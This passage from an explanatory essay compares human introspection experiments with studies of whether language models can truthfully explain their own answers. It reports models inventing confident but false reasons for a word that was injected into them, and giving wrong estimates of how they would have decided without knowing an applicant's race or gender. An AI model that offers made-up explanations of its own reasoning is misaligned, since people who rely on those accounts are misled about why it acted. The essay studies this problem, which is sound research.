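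The model also explained why the word had come to mind, but these explanations were false because Lindsey had chosen the word. In one of his two published examples, the model gave its explanation confidently, and in the other it backed away from a reason that made little sense. So its answer about whether it had meant the word depended on its internal states, but it made up the reason. After reading a false reminder, Henkel and Mather's students likewise gave reasons for choices they had not made.

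Lindsey works for Anthropic and tested only its models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model graded many of the answers. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably give better reports. The results may not hold for newer models or other companies' models.

### What should count as introspection

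Comșa and Shanahan, who studied Google's Gemini models, propose a modest definition of introspection. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan give two examples. In the first, they asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it had written it. The description listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that the model had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Some of the other claims could loosely match something in the network. For instance, the rhyme at the end of the first two lines did influence the lines that followed. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was mainly imitating how people describe writing a poem, so they don't count the report as introspective.

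The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Gemini could not look up this setting. When Comșa and Shanahan asked it directly to estimate the setting, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "HIGH". They count this as introspection because the setting affected the answer through the sentence. They note that some such answers are wrong, but they did not measure how often.

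Song and colleagues object that anyone could have made the same judgment by reading the two sentences. They would call a process introspective only if it gives a system more reliable information about its own states than an outsider could get with the same effort or less. This turns Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers into a definition. Lindsey prefers this definition to Comșa and Shanahan's and adds other requirements. For example, the link between state and report must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent its own state before putting it into words, although Lindsey admits he has no direct evidence that it does.

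Part of the disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. When a language model judges its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote, the process is closer to Bem's self-perception than to introspective access. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that, if Carruthers is right, people know their own minds in much the same way.

The definition matters when deciding whether to ask a model about itself. If Gemini can infer its sampling temperature only from the sentences it has written, an engineer can read those sentences herself. Asking the model helps her only if it can report something she cannot see.

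### Comparing a model with outside predictors

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to imagined situations, and trained other models to predict the same responses. The models predicted their own responses better than the other models did. Comșa and Shanahan describe this advantage as small and limited to short tasks.

Song and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no greater than this effect would produce. The equivalent for Ines would be an identical twin who explained her choices as well as she did. Researchers can rarely find such an observer for a person, but they can find or build models that are nearly alike.

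Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) extended the study of attribute weights to language models. As Lindsey describes the work, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions according to randomly generated weights, then asked the models to state those weights. The models reported them accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

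This design avoids two problems in the human experiments. People choosing homes could watch themselves choose, and they already knew what people usually want from a home. The models had no choices to look back on, and their weights were random, so general knowledge would not help anyone guess them. If a model has learned to weight daylight seven times as heavily as rent, knowing what tenants usually want would lead to the wrong answer.

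The training may still have taught the models a rule along with the behaviour. Someone who has practised choosing the brightest flat a thousand times could state her policy without examining any particular decision. She would know how she generally chooses, but this would not show that she remembers why she took one particular flat, and the same goes for a model. Work that Lindsey attributes to Wang and colleagues slightly weakens the worry that the models are reporting a rule learned in training. They made a model prefer risks by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, without changing the network's own settings, and it could still describe the preference.

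### What the model would have answered otherwise

In Sandis's example, Frank couldn't tell Maureen whether he would have hired her if she were a man. With a language model, someone can check how it would have answered if the case had been different. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared models' estimates of how they would have answered with their actual answers in the changed cases.

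They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone had to answer yes or no about a person, for instance whether to approve a loan. They made eight versions of each, covering two genders and four races, and a ninth with no information about either. For every version, they measured

response = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no").

A response of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a response of 1.34 means about a 79% chance of "yes". The researchers then calculated how far each response was from the same model's response when it really lacked the information.

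| Instruction to the model | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version with these details removed | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The models' answers were closest to their uninformed answers when they had no special instruction, and furthest away when Christian and Mazor asked them directly to estimate those uninformed answers. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 had slightly favoured male applicants, but when it estimated what it would have decided without knowing their gender, it favoured female applicants by a wider margin.

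A large distance does not always mean that a decision changed. Moving from a 90% to a 99.9% chance of "yes" adds 4.7 to the response, but the answer is "yes" either way. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but the responses were poor estimates of what the models would otherwise have answered.

Christian and Mazor compare this with hindsight bias in people. The results are similar, but the causes may be quite different. For example, the instructions may have made the models more inclined to say "yes", as they did for Qwen. The researchers also asked the models only for a decision, not an explanation.

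Christian and Mazor let the models do something people cannot, which was to send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy received only the text of that question. When asked to estimate its uninformed answer, GPT-4.1 used this option 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these questions, although it revealed the gender through a pronoun in 18% of them. If the question reveals neither, the copy gives the answer that the model was trying to estimate, whereas Frank would have to forget who had applied and make his decision again.

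### What the human experiments can lend

The experimental designs are the most useful part of the work on people for researchers studying language models, and several work better on models. Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of the students who said "Tide" would have said it without the word pair. With a model, researchers can remove the pair, ask again many times, and measure how much the pair changed the model's chance of answering "Tide". They can also run a fairer observer comparison by giving a second model the entire conversation. If the second model explains the first model's answer just as well, the first model's explanation is no evidence that it used its stored states.

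The human experiments are also a good reason not to judge an explanation by how it sounds. The reasons people gave for swapped faces were hard to tell from the reasons they gave for their real choices. Lindsey's model likewise explained a word it had never chosen. Models have more text to imitate than any person could read, so a natural-sounding reason from a model is even weaker evidence of why it gave an answer.

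We can't use the human experiments to estimate how accurately a language model explains its own answers. Even among people, accuracy on one task does not carry over to another. Morris and colleagues found that people reported their attribute weights much more accurately for homes than for films, so the result for homes is a poor guide to how well a person can report on films. It is a far worse guide to a program that learned from text and keeps its past in a context window. For the same reason, P.S.'s story about the chicken shed does not show that a model's explanations are usually false.

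In none of these experiments did researchers check a model's stated reason for a particular choice and then ask for it again later. Researchers could have a model recommend flats, change one detail at a time to find out what each recommendation depended on, and ask the model for its reason. They could ask again after thousands of words on another subject, and then in a new conversation that contained only a short summary of the first. If the answers were right at first and got worse only with the summary, the model would have been relying on something the summary left out.

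Ines can try a simple version of this. She can start a new conversation, change the walk to forty minutes, leave everything else the same, and ask for a recommendation several times. If the chatbot still picks the fourth flat every time, but stops picking it when she raises the rent instead, the short walk was probably not the deciding factor.
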